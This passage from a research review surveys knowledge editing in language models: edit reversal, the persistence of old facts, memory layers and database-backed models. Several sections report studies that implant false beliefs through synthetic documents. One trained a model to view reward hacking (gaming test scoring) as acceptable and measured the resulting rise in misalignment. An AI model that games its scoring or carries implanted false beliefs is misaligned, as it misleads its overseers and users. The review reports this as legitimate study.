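A model can also learn a fact in a way that lets it answer questions in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. Real facts showed a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned it in training. Edits still have this limitation in 2026. In the diffusion models that Guo and colleagues studied, reversed questions needed a separate edit.

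Similar gaps exist between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), Qi, Fernández and Bisazza found that larger models gave more correct answers in most languages, but their answers were no more consistent across languages. When the researchers inserted a few facts in English, the new answers carried over only to languages where the model's answers had already closely matched its English ones. The sample was small and the models are now old, but the result suggests that the languages shared only some stored facts.

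Rules are a further complication because the same rule can be written as a formula, a sentence or a worked example. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote a false version of each in all three forms. For instance, they changed the formula for the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$, so 16 and 9 give 5 instead of 12.

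Causal tracing in GPT-J found the strongest effects at layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula and description, and at layers 13 to 15 for worked examples of the rule. In three other models, the strongest effects also came earlier for formulas and descriptions than for examples. The researchers therefore extended MEMIT to make one update in early layers for the formula and description together, and another in middle layers for the example. On GPT-J, this raised the score for applying the new rule consistently across the three forms from 11.3% with MEMIT to 84.9%.

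It would be easy to credit the choice of layers for this, but the comparison changes two things at once. MEMIT edited one form at a time, while the new method, DMLE, wrote all three. Tests on Qwen2-7B help to separate the two effects:

| Method | Applies the rule to numbers | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All forms, same layers, separate updates | 50.6% | 82.5% |
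| All forms, same layers, joint update | 51.4% | 84.3% |
| DMLE | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Nearly all the gain in consistency came from writing every form. Using different layers mainly helped with numerical examples, where it added about 13 points. Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence that the forms lie at different depths. The ablation is stronger evidence that a model does not automatically apply a new formula it has learned, so an editor has to write the formula and its applications separately.

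### Too entangled or too separate

Interference and damage to same-subject facts suggest that facts are entangled, but failed consequences could mean the opposite. If a model keeps separate versions of a fact for different depths, directions and forms, an edit may fail because it reaches only one of them. The fact would then be divided into units smaller than a triple.

The wrong answers help distinguish these explanations. An edit that damaged the model's ability to chain facts should make the old answer rarer along with the new one, whereas an edit that missed another copy of the fact should leave the model still giving the old answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted old answers to MQuAKE questions answered without written reasoning. When the edited fact came late in the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer to 44.3% of questions before PMET's edits and 41.9% after them. When the edited fact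 came first, the rate fell from 38.4% to 23.6%. These results favour the missed-copy explanation, although an old answer that the edit had only suppressed might also resurface in a chain.

Models can also reason well with new facts given in the prompt. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) put the edited facts in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B and trained the model to break each question into steps. It answered an average of 95.5% of multi-hop questions correctly, even though some prompts also contained irrelevant facts. With ROME, the same model answered 8.8% correctly. The comparison isn't equal, since only the first model had special training in reasoning. But the result shows that a model of this size can follow chains of facts when it has the new facts in a form it can use at every step.

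Other results do point to entanglement. When ROME edited Guinea's head of state, the model's answer about the country's capital also changed, and a missed copy of the original fact can't explain that. A ROME edit affects any question that produces a similar key at the edited layer, so one edit can change unrelated facts and still miss a copy of the fact it targets. The Guinea edit affects unrelated questions that name Guinea, but may not affect a question about its head of state that identifies the country only indirectly.

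## Whether an edit replaces the old fact or suppresses it

If a model stored each fact as one item in one place, overwriting that item would remove the old fact. Chained questions can still produce the old answer after an edit, which suggests that editing methods sometimes miss a copy. But the model may also still store the old answer to the edited question itself, even though it now gives the new one. To test this, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single change to the weights that would undo many different edits.

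### One mask for many edits

The mask used by Holmov and colleagues is a grid of zeros and ones, with one entry for each weight in an edited MLP output matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest at their edited values. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits, each applied to a separate copy of the model. A single mask should not be able to reverse all the edits if each one worked in a different way.

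The training minimised

$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - 0.1) + \max\left(0,\; 3 - \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o^*)}\right),$$

where $s$ is the share of weights set to zero and $P$ is the masked model's prediction. The first term keeps its predictions close to those of the unedited model. The second penalises masks that remove more than 10% of the weights, and the third asks for the old object $o$ to be about 20 times as likely as the new object $o^*$ (since $e^3 \approx 20$).

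For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts in one batch and trained the mask on only one of the edited layers. The table shows results for edits they did not use to train the mask.

| Editor and model | Weights set to zero | Old object preferred to new | Same top prediction as unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
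| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 on ten relations that were absent from their training. A mask can't contain the answers to facts it was never trained on, so the edited model must still contain information that favours the old objects.

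It is less clear how much of this information is knowledge. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that unedited GPT-2 XL correctly completed only 21.7% of their CounterFact prompts. Many reversals in that model must therefore restore an earlier guess, or an earlier preference between two wrong continuations, rather than a fact the model could state.

### An oversized signal

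Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. In their account, the edited MLP writes an unusually strong signal for the new object, and attention in later layers follows that signal. Later MLPs still carry the old fact, but it no longer reaches the output.

To support this, they measured how much each layer adds to an object's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 0.13 for an ordinary fact and 4.55, or 35 times as much, for a fact written by ROME. Attention contributions jumped in the layers that followed. In LLaMA-3.2 the jump came later, at layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs contributed roughly as much for edited facts as for original ones. Applying the mask removed the peaks in attention and left the contributions of those MLPs mostly unchanged.

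The evidence for an oversized signal is good, at least in GPT-2 XL. The model gave new objects an average probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit, compared with 0.045 for the original objects before editing. In LLaMA-3.2 both averages were below 0.001, although the new objects' average was still about eight times higher.

The evidence about attention is harder to interpret. Only attention can carry ROME's change from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt, so attention would contribute more to the new object even if the edit had completely replaced the old fact. Similar MLP contributions don't show that the later MLPs encode the old object either.

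*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) associates excess attention in edited models with damage to their other answers, and suggests that editing hard-codes the new fact into the model's computation. When the researchers stopped editing methods from exploiting changes in attention, edits to hard facts often failed, but edits to easy ones still succeeded. Editing methods therefore seem to often rely on excess attention as a shortcut.

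Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. However, ROME spreads each update over the whole matrix, so if the mask deletes some of the entries, the matrix no longer returns the value that ROME calculated. An editor that solved for the remaining weights alone might do much better. Testing ROME with a random mask of the same size would also provide a useful comparison.

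### What recovering an old answer can show

An editor of this kind adds an update $\Delta$ to the old weights, so that $W' = W + \Delta$. Canceling $\Delta$ restores the unedited model and all its answers, wherever it stored them. Suppose someone adds 2 to a spreadsheet cell containing 4. Subtracting 2 recovers the 4, but the cell contained only a 6 in the meantime. If every edit had added 2, the same subtraction would recover all the old values. A shared mask that reverses many edits could work similarly.

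The old answer can also return without any further change to the weights, if a prompt leads to a key that barely overlaps with the edited one. This can happen even in a memory with only one matrix and no spare copy of the answer. For example, the two-weight memory with weights (3, 1) gives 4 for both the key (1, 1) and the key (2, −2), since 3 + 1 = 4 and 6 − 2 = 4. After the edit to (4, 2), the first key gives 6, but the second still gives 8 − 4 = 4.

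Baser and colleagues recovered old answers from edited models without changing the edited weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 artificial vectors, placed before the prompt. On other facts, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction in 80% of cases, averaged over five editors and three models. A prefix of ordinary text tokens did so in 49%. In models edited with MEMIT, the trained prefix reduced what the edit added to the MLPs' output by 64% to 87%, so the edit largely stopped having an effect.

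That can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The prefix also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so it seems to improve recall in general. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't show that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used an even simpler method that needs no training. They split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and deleted the largest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest one pointed in nearly the same direction as ROME's update (a cosine similarity of 0.98). Deleting it restored the original next token for 87% of edits, and deleting the 11 largest restored it for 94%. The best rates were 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 and about 63% in Qwen2.5.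 Here the edit looks like an addition to weights that still work much as they did before.

Cancelling the update doesn't explain everything, though. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT divides each edit among five layers, and the mask removed only 4.5% of the weights in one of them. Even deleting that layer's whole update would have left the other four. With ROME, only 18% of the weights that the masks removed had received large updates. And because a mask sets weights to zero, it deletes their old values along with the new ones. When Holmov and colleagues instead zeroed the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most, the models preferred the old object in over 90% of cases, so whatever favours the old object evidently doesn't depend on those weights. It may lie in the rest of the matrix or in other layers, as the redundant recall paths in unedited models would suggest.

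To separate these possibilities, researchers could take an unedited model and replace the output of the layer that ROME would edit, at the subject's last token, with that layer's output for a different subject. If the model still recalled the fact, other layers could supply it. If it didn't, the edit would have changed something the fact depended on, and the mask would merely have repaired the damage. Researchers could also teach a model invented facts by training a single matrix, edit the facts there, and then apply the mask, in which case any recovery would have to come from that matrix.

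Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or learned editors such as MEND. Baser and colleagues have since trained the same kind of mask on AlphaEdit's edits, and it restored the original top prediction in 71% to 78% of cases. Youssef and colleagues reversed over 70% of MEND's edits by deleting only the largest component of each edited matrix.

AlphaEdit's edits were harder to reverse with their method. They had to delete 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL to restore 81% of the original outputs, and 2,162 in Llama 3 to restore 64%. The models recovered these outputs despite losing so much of the edited matrices, which is some evidence that other layers hold the old answers. But the test compared only the next token. The original continuation of "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" was "the city of Madrid", and a model could match the first token, "the",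 without knowing anything about the university.

A model can lose an edit without recovering the old answer. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. That rate measures only whether the new answers survived, not what the model answered in place of the lost ones, so the drop alone isn't evidence that the old facts came back.

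### Prompts that bring the old answer back

An edited model can also return to the old answer in some contexts. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this "superficial editing" in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. If an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but answers "Joe Biden" again if the prompt first asks, "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

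Xie and colleagues put one of three kinds of text before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated, or a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer.

| Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
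| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates don't measure how often ordinary edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer. AlphaEdit's scores are more striking because it was not used to select the cases and still did worst on two of the three kinds of text.

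They traced the old answer to attention heads in later layers. For ROME edits, switching off the most important heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Later MLPs tended to make the old answer less likely. This fits poorly with Holmov and colleagues' account, in which later attention favours the new object and the MLPs carry the old one.

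The prompts may explain the difference. All three kinds of text concern the old object, and usually name it, so the attention heads could be copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. Putting a third object in the added text would test this. If the model then gave the third object as often as it had given the old one, the results would be little evidence of whether the old fact had survived, though they would still show that the new fact is easy to override.

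### Giving one answer and accepting two

Most editing tests require a model to produce an answer, but a model can also judge an answer that someone else proposes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that an update can affect these two abilities differently. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences expressing each. They then fine-tuned models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, until the models had learned the facts.

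Next, Davidson and colleagues put a new answer into every training sentence and continued training. The models then answered open questions with the new answer instead of the old one. But when the researchers asked whether each answer was correct, the models often said yes to both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

The models had learned the old facts from a handful of sentences, yet training on a replacement still left a trace of them. The old facts were invented, so repetition on the web can't explain why they survived. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both answers is reasonable for some relations, since a disease can have two cures. It is a clearer failure for relations that allow only one answer, such as a country's capital.

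This experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that ROME or AlphaEdit would leave models in the same state. But it shows that the usual test of an edit can miss an old fact that the model still accepts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) similarly reports that after researchers wrote 20 more facts into a model, some earlier ones no longer appeared in its answers but were still detectable in the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

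### Training on many documents about the new fact

Another way to change a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of texts written as if the new version were true. Each edit then implants a detailed story instead of a triple. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold facts implanted this way.

For each false fact, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. They used a language model to turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tested 24 facts, one at a time, from plausible recent events to blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they either put each fact in the prompt or split its description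 into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to write those into the model's weights.

One fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. A model that had absorbed this should use 450°F when writing code for a smart oven and account for the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and prompted models both passed such tests for most facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, much as edited models can recall a new fact but fail to use it in multi-step reasoning.

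Only the document-trained models kept giving the false answers when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles, but this lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. In another test, a second model argued against the false claim over four turns, and the trained models often defended it. Letting a trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens also made little difference. Blatant falsehoods were less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

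This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the editing method, because document training presented each fact in thousands of contexts, while AlphaEdit used a list of short claims. The diversity of the training text seems to matter in itself, since fine-tuning on paraphrases of the same description generalised less well than fine-tuning on varied documents.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones, using 200 general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted facts. After training on documents, the probe mostly classified the new version as true and the original as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. This can't show that the original fact is gone, because putting the false fact in the prompt, which changes no weights, had much the same effect on the probe.

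A stricter test used probes trained to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones, which were all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. The model had no old fact to replace for events after that date. The probes may also detect something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

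In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) decoded the middle layers of Qwen3-8B while it answered and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but rarely in a model trained on documents about that fact. The trained model still flagged other falsehoods.

However, Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about roughly ten thousand facts, each with its fact stated in a special tag in the prompt. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the readout responded just as weakly. The model had never trained on that fact, and nothing had targeted the true version in its weights, so a model can evidently process a falsehood as if it were true while still storing the truth. Training on documents about a single fact also made the models worse at telling real people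 and places from invented ones, which bears on whether facts can be changed separately.

Later training can reveal an old association that questioning does not. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. The model endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates. They then rewarded it for hacking coding tests, which often makes models more harmful in general. Stating in the prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable prevents this effect, so they expected the implanted belief to prevent it too.

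The models trained on documents became more harmful than those without them, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did shape what the models learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but struggle to override an existing one. A single fact, such as the temperature for baking a cake, may be easier to replace, because the link between cheating and bad character probably appears in far more of a model's training data.

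## Models built to keep facts apart

The answers in the two-weight memory interfere with each other because it stores three of them in two dimensions. With a third weight, the questions could have the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an editor could change any answer without affecting the others. A neural network could do the same for facts, so entanglement is avoidable in principle. But separate slots take up much more space, and a counting argument gives a rough estimate of how much.

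A network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. Suppose it must be able to store any assignment of $V$ possible objects to $K$ subjects. There are $V^K$ such assignments, and each needs its own setting, so

$$bW \ge K \log_2 V.$$

If a model stores the author of each of 16,384 books, and there are as many possible authors, each fact takes at least 14 bits. *KARLA* (2026) puts the capacity of trained language models at about two bits per parameter, so 14 bits would take seven parameters. A neuron reserved for one fact would need hundreds or thousands of parameters, because the vector it adds to the residual stream has that many numbers. A model of a given size can therefore hold far more facts if they share weights.

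### Calculating an MLP from a list of facts

Most researchers who study stored facts start with a trained model and look for the facts inside it. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) started with a list of facts and calculated the weights of an MLP that stores them. The first part of the MLP turns each subject's vector into a short code for the right object, and the second part expands the code into a full-length vector. The code needs only about $\log V$ numbers, which saves most of the space.

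Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analysed a simpler construction, whose output matrix is a sum with one term per fact. Let $k_i$ be the vector for subject $i$ and $v_i$ the vector for its object. The MLP gives the right answer if its output matches $v_i$ better than any other object's vector. Its lead over a rival object $v_j$ is

$$\gamma_{ij} = (v_i - v_j)^{\top}v_i\,S(k_i, k_i) + \sum_{t \neq i}(v_i - v_j)^{\top}v_t\,S(k_t, k_i),$$

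where $S$ measures how similar two subjects look inside the MLP. The first term comes from the fact itself, and the sum is the interference from all the others. The answer stays right as long as the total is positive. Every fact can therefore disturb every other without changing a single answer, and an MLP needs no separate slots to store a list correctly.

Garcia and colleagues tested editing on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books. Its MLP had 512 neurons, one for every 32 facts. To change some of these facts, they replaced the MLP with a new one trained on the whole revised list, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares this replacement with ordinary editing methods, which changed the existing MLP.

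| Method | Edited facts right, 2% edited | Other facts right, 2% edited | Edited facts right, 10% edited | Other facts right, 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 89.6% | 98.1% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| MEMIT | 64.3% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 0.9% | 83.4% | 0.1% |

The swap also left the model's predictions of other words nearly unchanged. Dugan and colleagues had reported similar results for an earlier version of the test. These results show that the rest of a model can use whichever facts its memory contains. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can change one fact in an existing memory, because swapping replaces the entire memory. Changing one author this way requires a new round of training and the full list of 16,384 facts, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model.

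The editors' poor results may be partly due to crowding. In a second experiment, which used a larger MLP with 1,024 neurons, the best editor's combined score at 10% rose from 0.550 to 0.847. Garcia and colleagues also built that MLP by a different method, so the extra neurons may not be the only reason for the improvement.

The transformer itself needed an unusual design. Its attention layer passes on a slightly noisy version of each book's vector, so the right author has to score clearly higher than the others. Dugan and colleagues found that MLPs that packed in more facts were harder for the rest of the model to use. Attention can also memorise facts. Garcia and colleagues found that a model stored two to eight times as many facts when it had to recall only the list it had trained with, and not a new list swapped in later. For the editing test, they fixed some of attention's weights to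 stop it from memorising facts.

Each book in the test was a single token with only one fact attached, its author. The test therefore did not cover multiple facts about the same subject, which are the hardest to separate in ordinary models.

### Memory layers with a million slots

A memory layer replaces one of a model's MLPs with a large table of trainable slots. Each slot $i$ has an address $a_i$ and contents $c_i$, both of them vectors. For each token, the layer computes a query $q$ from the residual stream, finds the slots whose addresses match it best, and returns a weighted average of their contents:

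$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i\,c_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{a_i^{\top}q}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{a_j^{\top}q}}.$$

The layer then rescales the result according to the context. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) put a table of one million slots in the 12th of 22 layers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each token reads 32 slots in each of four parallel look-ups, so the model leaves most of the table unused in any given answer.

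This alone does not keep facts apart. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a new fact used, the model forgot much of what it had known, because some slots also serve grammar or general knowledge. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, trains only the slots with the highest scores on

$$\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\log\frac{B + 1}{B_i + 1}.$$

Here $n_i$ is how often the new text uses slot $i$, $B$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $B_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that accounts for 1% of the new text's look-ups and appears in nine batches scores $0.01 \times \log(1001/10) \approx 0.046$. A slot that accounts for 5% but appears in every batch scores zero, so the method does not change it.

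Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, by training it on paraphrases of each fact. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. It fell by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which trained 500 slots at a time, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two methods.

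Even so, facts do not have slots of their own. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that a question shared with every paraphrase of its answer, and typically found between 100 and 500. They found 477 for a question about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, although training 25 slots was enough to teach the model the answer. The important look-ups often happened at the edges of names, which suggests that many of these slots belong to a person or thing rather than to one fact about it.

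The experiment also tested learning new facts rather than replacing old ones, and measured damage with general benchmarks. A model could learn the new facts and score well on the benchmarks while losing other facts about Smith-de Bruin. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been trained, which makes the method easier to adopt. It also reports little forgetting, but the balance between learning and retention depended on the task when it used its alternative rule for choosing slots.

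### Fetching facts from a database

Limited memory language models store facts outside the network. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark the facts in a Wikipedia corpus and collected 54.6 million triples in a database. They inserted a database look-up before each marked fact in the training text. For a sentence about Napoleon's birthplace, the text would contain a query with "Napoleon" and the relation, then the answer from the database, then the rest of the sentence.

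Zhao and colleagues trained the model to predict the queries and the ordinary words, but left the retrieved answers out of the loss. Training therefore encouraged the model to learn when to write a query but did little to make it memorise the answer. In use, the model writes a query, and a separate program finds the most similar record and inserts that record's object into the text. Editing a record changes the fact without changing any weights.

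*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector from the model's last layer, and the triples with short pieces of text. Its largest database had 2.2 billion entries. The table compares the 382-million-parameter model from the first study and a 360-million-parameter model from the second with ordinary models of the same size and training data. T-REx consists of factual statements with a missing word to fill in, PopQA covers lesser-known subjects, and SimpleQA consists of difficult short questions.

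| Model and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| Feldman and colleagues, SimpleQA | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |

On SimpleQA, this very small model did about as well as GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. But both models still completed at least a third of the T-REx statements with the database off. Some of these answers may be good guesses, such as "actor" for a person's profession. Others are probably facts the network learned anyway, from passages where the marking step missed them or from the words around them. If someone changes the record of such a fact and the model skips the look-up, it could still give the old version.

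Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on facts about invented authors. After they removed the records for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen those facts, and its other abilities did not suffer. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked 12,228 deletions one by one. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases. That figure may understate what the weights contain, because in at least some of these runs the look-up returned "unknown", and a model trained to copy look-ups might repeat that.

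With retrieval on, the deleted answer came back in 0.7% of cases with the original database and in 13.6% with a small database that Raeesi and Roed had filled with similar records. For example, after they deleted the record for the capital of the United States, the model found another that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government. In a different database, it found the record for the largest city and answered "New York City". Their settings made such errors more likely, because the program returned the closest record even when it matched poorly.

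In these cases the records are perfectly separate, but the look-up retrieves the wrong one. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which selects one fact per question from an external store, warns that a larger store offers more wrong facts to choose from. Feldman and colleagues, however, found that expanding their database almost tenfold barely affected how well their model predicted text that the smaller database already covered. Still, most of the model's mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Forcing a look-up before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model also didn't look facts up often enough.

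Dropping triples also makes editing harder. Feldman and colleagues' database has an entry for every marked passage, so a fact that appears in 50 articles has 50 entries. An editor has to find them all, much as an editor of an ordinary model has to find every copy in the weights. But the entries are readable, which makes the search far easier.

### Changing one person's employer

Suppose that Nora Lind, an invented engineer born in Malmö, leaves Volvo, headquartered in Gothenburg, for Ericsson, headquartered in Stockholm. None of these studies tested such a case, but the designs suggest what would happen.

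When a model retrieves facts from a database of triples, each fact is stored separately and can be changed separately as long as retrieval works. For example, an editor can replace "Volvo" with "Ericsson" in the record (Nora Lind, employer, Volvo) without changing the record of her birthplace, and the model will still output "Malmö" if it retrieves that record.

A user then asks where Lind's employer has its headquarters. If the model writes out its steps, it can look up her employer, get "Ericsson", then look up Ericsson's headquarters and get "Stockholm". The first answer is now in the text, so the second look-up uses the same record as a direct question about Ericsson. This avoids the problem ordinary models have with multi-hop questions, where the second fact may be missing from the layers where it is needed.

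The model might instead send a single query for the city where Lind works. If the database has no such record, the program could return her birthplace. Or the database may contain (Nora Lind, office, Gothenburg), extracted from an old article. Changing the record of her employer doesn't update that record, or one that lists Lind among Volvo's engineers. A list of triples doesn't specify which records depend on which others, and it can't contain every consequence of a new job. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Raeesi and Roed tested questions that combine several facts.

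In the memory-layer model, the editor trains on sentences such as "Nora Lind works at Ericsson" and updates the 500 highest-scoring slots. Facts about other people should be fairly safe, since few of them rely on those slots. Lind's birthplace is at greater risk because, as with ROME's keys, questions about her job and her birthplace use the same slots at the last token of her name. The scoring rule favours slots that are common in the new text and rare elsewhere, so it tends to select slots specific to Lind. Adding sentences about her birthplace to the training text might help, but the editor would have to know which facts to protect.

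The headquarters question is also harder for this model, because layer 12 may supply "Ericsson" too late for the model to look up Stockholm. Writing out the steps would again help. The old link to Volvo may remain in slots that the editor didn't train or in the model's ordinary MLPs.

### Lookup in a large model

All the tests of changing, deleting or adding facts described above used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The database-backed models come closest to letting each fact be changed separately, and their databases are large, but the evidence that they can delete facts cleanly comes from tests that used invented authors and single-fact questions. Much larger models now have built-in look-up tables, but the entries do not correspond to facts.

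The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced one such design, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). An ordinary model needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person. Engram looks up familiar sequences of tokens in a table, so the early layers have less of this work to do. DeepSeek designed it to save computation rather than to make facts editable.

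*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters in two of its layers. At each token, each of these layers takes the sequences formed by the last two, three and four tokens. A hash function, a fixed rule that converts a sequence into a table position, selects an entry from each of eight tables for every sequence length. With about 16 million entries per table and 256 numbers per entry, the total is

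$$2 \times 3 \times 8 \times 16\text{ million} \times 256 \approx 196\text{ billion}.$$

The model joins the entries into one vector and compares it with the residual stream. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that a gate then reduces the table's contribution when it conflicts with the context. *NGM* (2026) lists several related designs, including one in a Qwen model that also uses hashed sequences.

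An editor could find exactly which entries a phrase uses, since they depend only on its tokens. But those entries hold whatever helps the model after that phrase, which could include many facts about one person. There are also far more possible token sequences than entries, so unrelated phrases share some entries, though they will rarely share all eight entries for a given sequence length.

The sequences are also short. If each word and the comma in "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one token, the longest sequence ending at "Wales" leaves out "Diana". The same sequence appears in "Catherine, Princess of Wales", so changing its entries could affect answers about both women. A question about Prince William's mother would use other entries, so the edit might not change the answer. The gate might also suppress an edit that contradicted what the rest of the model had computed about Diana.

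## How to state an editing task when facts are not separate

Even when a database stores each triple in its own record, someone must decide which other records a change should affect. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, the winner of the 1998 Most Valuable Player award in American professional basketball. The new triple doesn't specify whether the edited model should still place Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, in that year's finals, whether it should now put Miller on the Bulls, or whether the slogan "Be like Mike" should become "Be like Reggie".

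### What a single triple leaves open

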